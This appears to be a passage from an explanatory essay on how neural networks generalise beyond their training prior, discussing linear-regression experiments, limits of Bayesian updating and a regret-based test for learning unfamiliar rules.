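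Some small experiments show networks learning beyond their training prior. Hülskamp and colleagues describe work by Allan Raventós and colleagues (2023) and by Chase Goddard and colleagues (2025) on networks that learn to fit linear relationships. When the training data contain only a few different slopes, the network forecasts like a Bayesian who considers only those slopes. With enough different slopes, it forecasts like a Bayesian who considers every slope. Judged by the training prior, this is a mistake, because that prior gave zero weight to any slope missing from the training data. But it makes the network much better at fitting new lines.

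An exact Bayesian can never do this, because updating can't raise a hypothesis's weight from zero. The network's inductive bias has filled in the gaps between the examples, but it has generalised only from some straight lines to all straight lines. Training on many lines doesn't guarantee that a network will learn to fit curves.

The experiment with enlarged column values tests a different ability, which is applying a familiar rule to unusual inputs. The correct rule was still in the prior, but the network's forecasts got worse compared with those of the sampling method. A system that had learned a general method of inference should be able to use familiar rules on unfamiliar inputs and eventually discover unfamiliar rules.

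Researchers can use regret to measure the second ability. Suppose they invent a rule that takes 30 bits to state and check that nothing like it appears in the training data. A universal predictor's regret against someone who knew the rule would never exceed about 30 bits plus a constant. If a network loses an extra 0.05 bits on every outcome, its total extra loss is 50 bits after 1,000 outcomes, which could still be loss from the period before it learned the rule. After 10,000 outcomes the total is 500 bits, which shows that it has not learned the rule. The test needs long records, and many networks accept only a limited amount of data at once. By Putnam's argument, every computable system will fail on some rule, so the useful measurements are how many kinds of unfamiliar rule a system can learn and how much data it needs for each.
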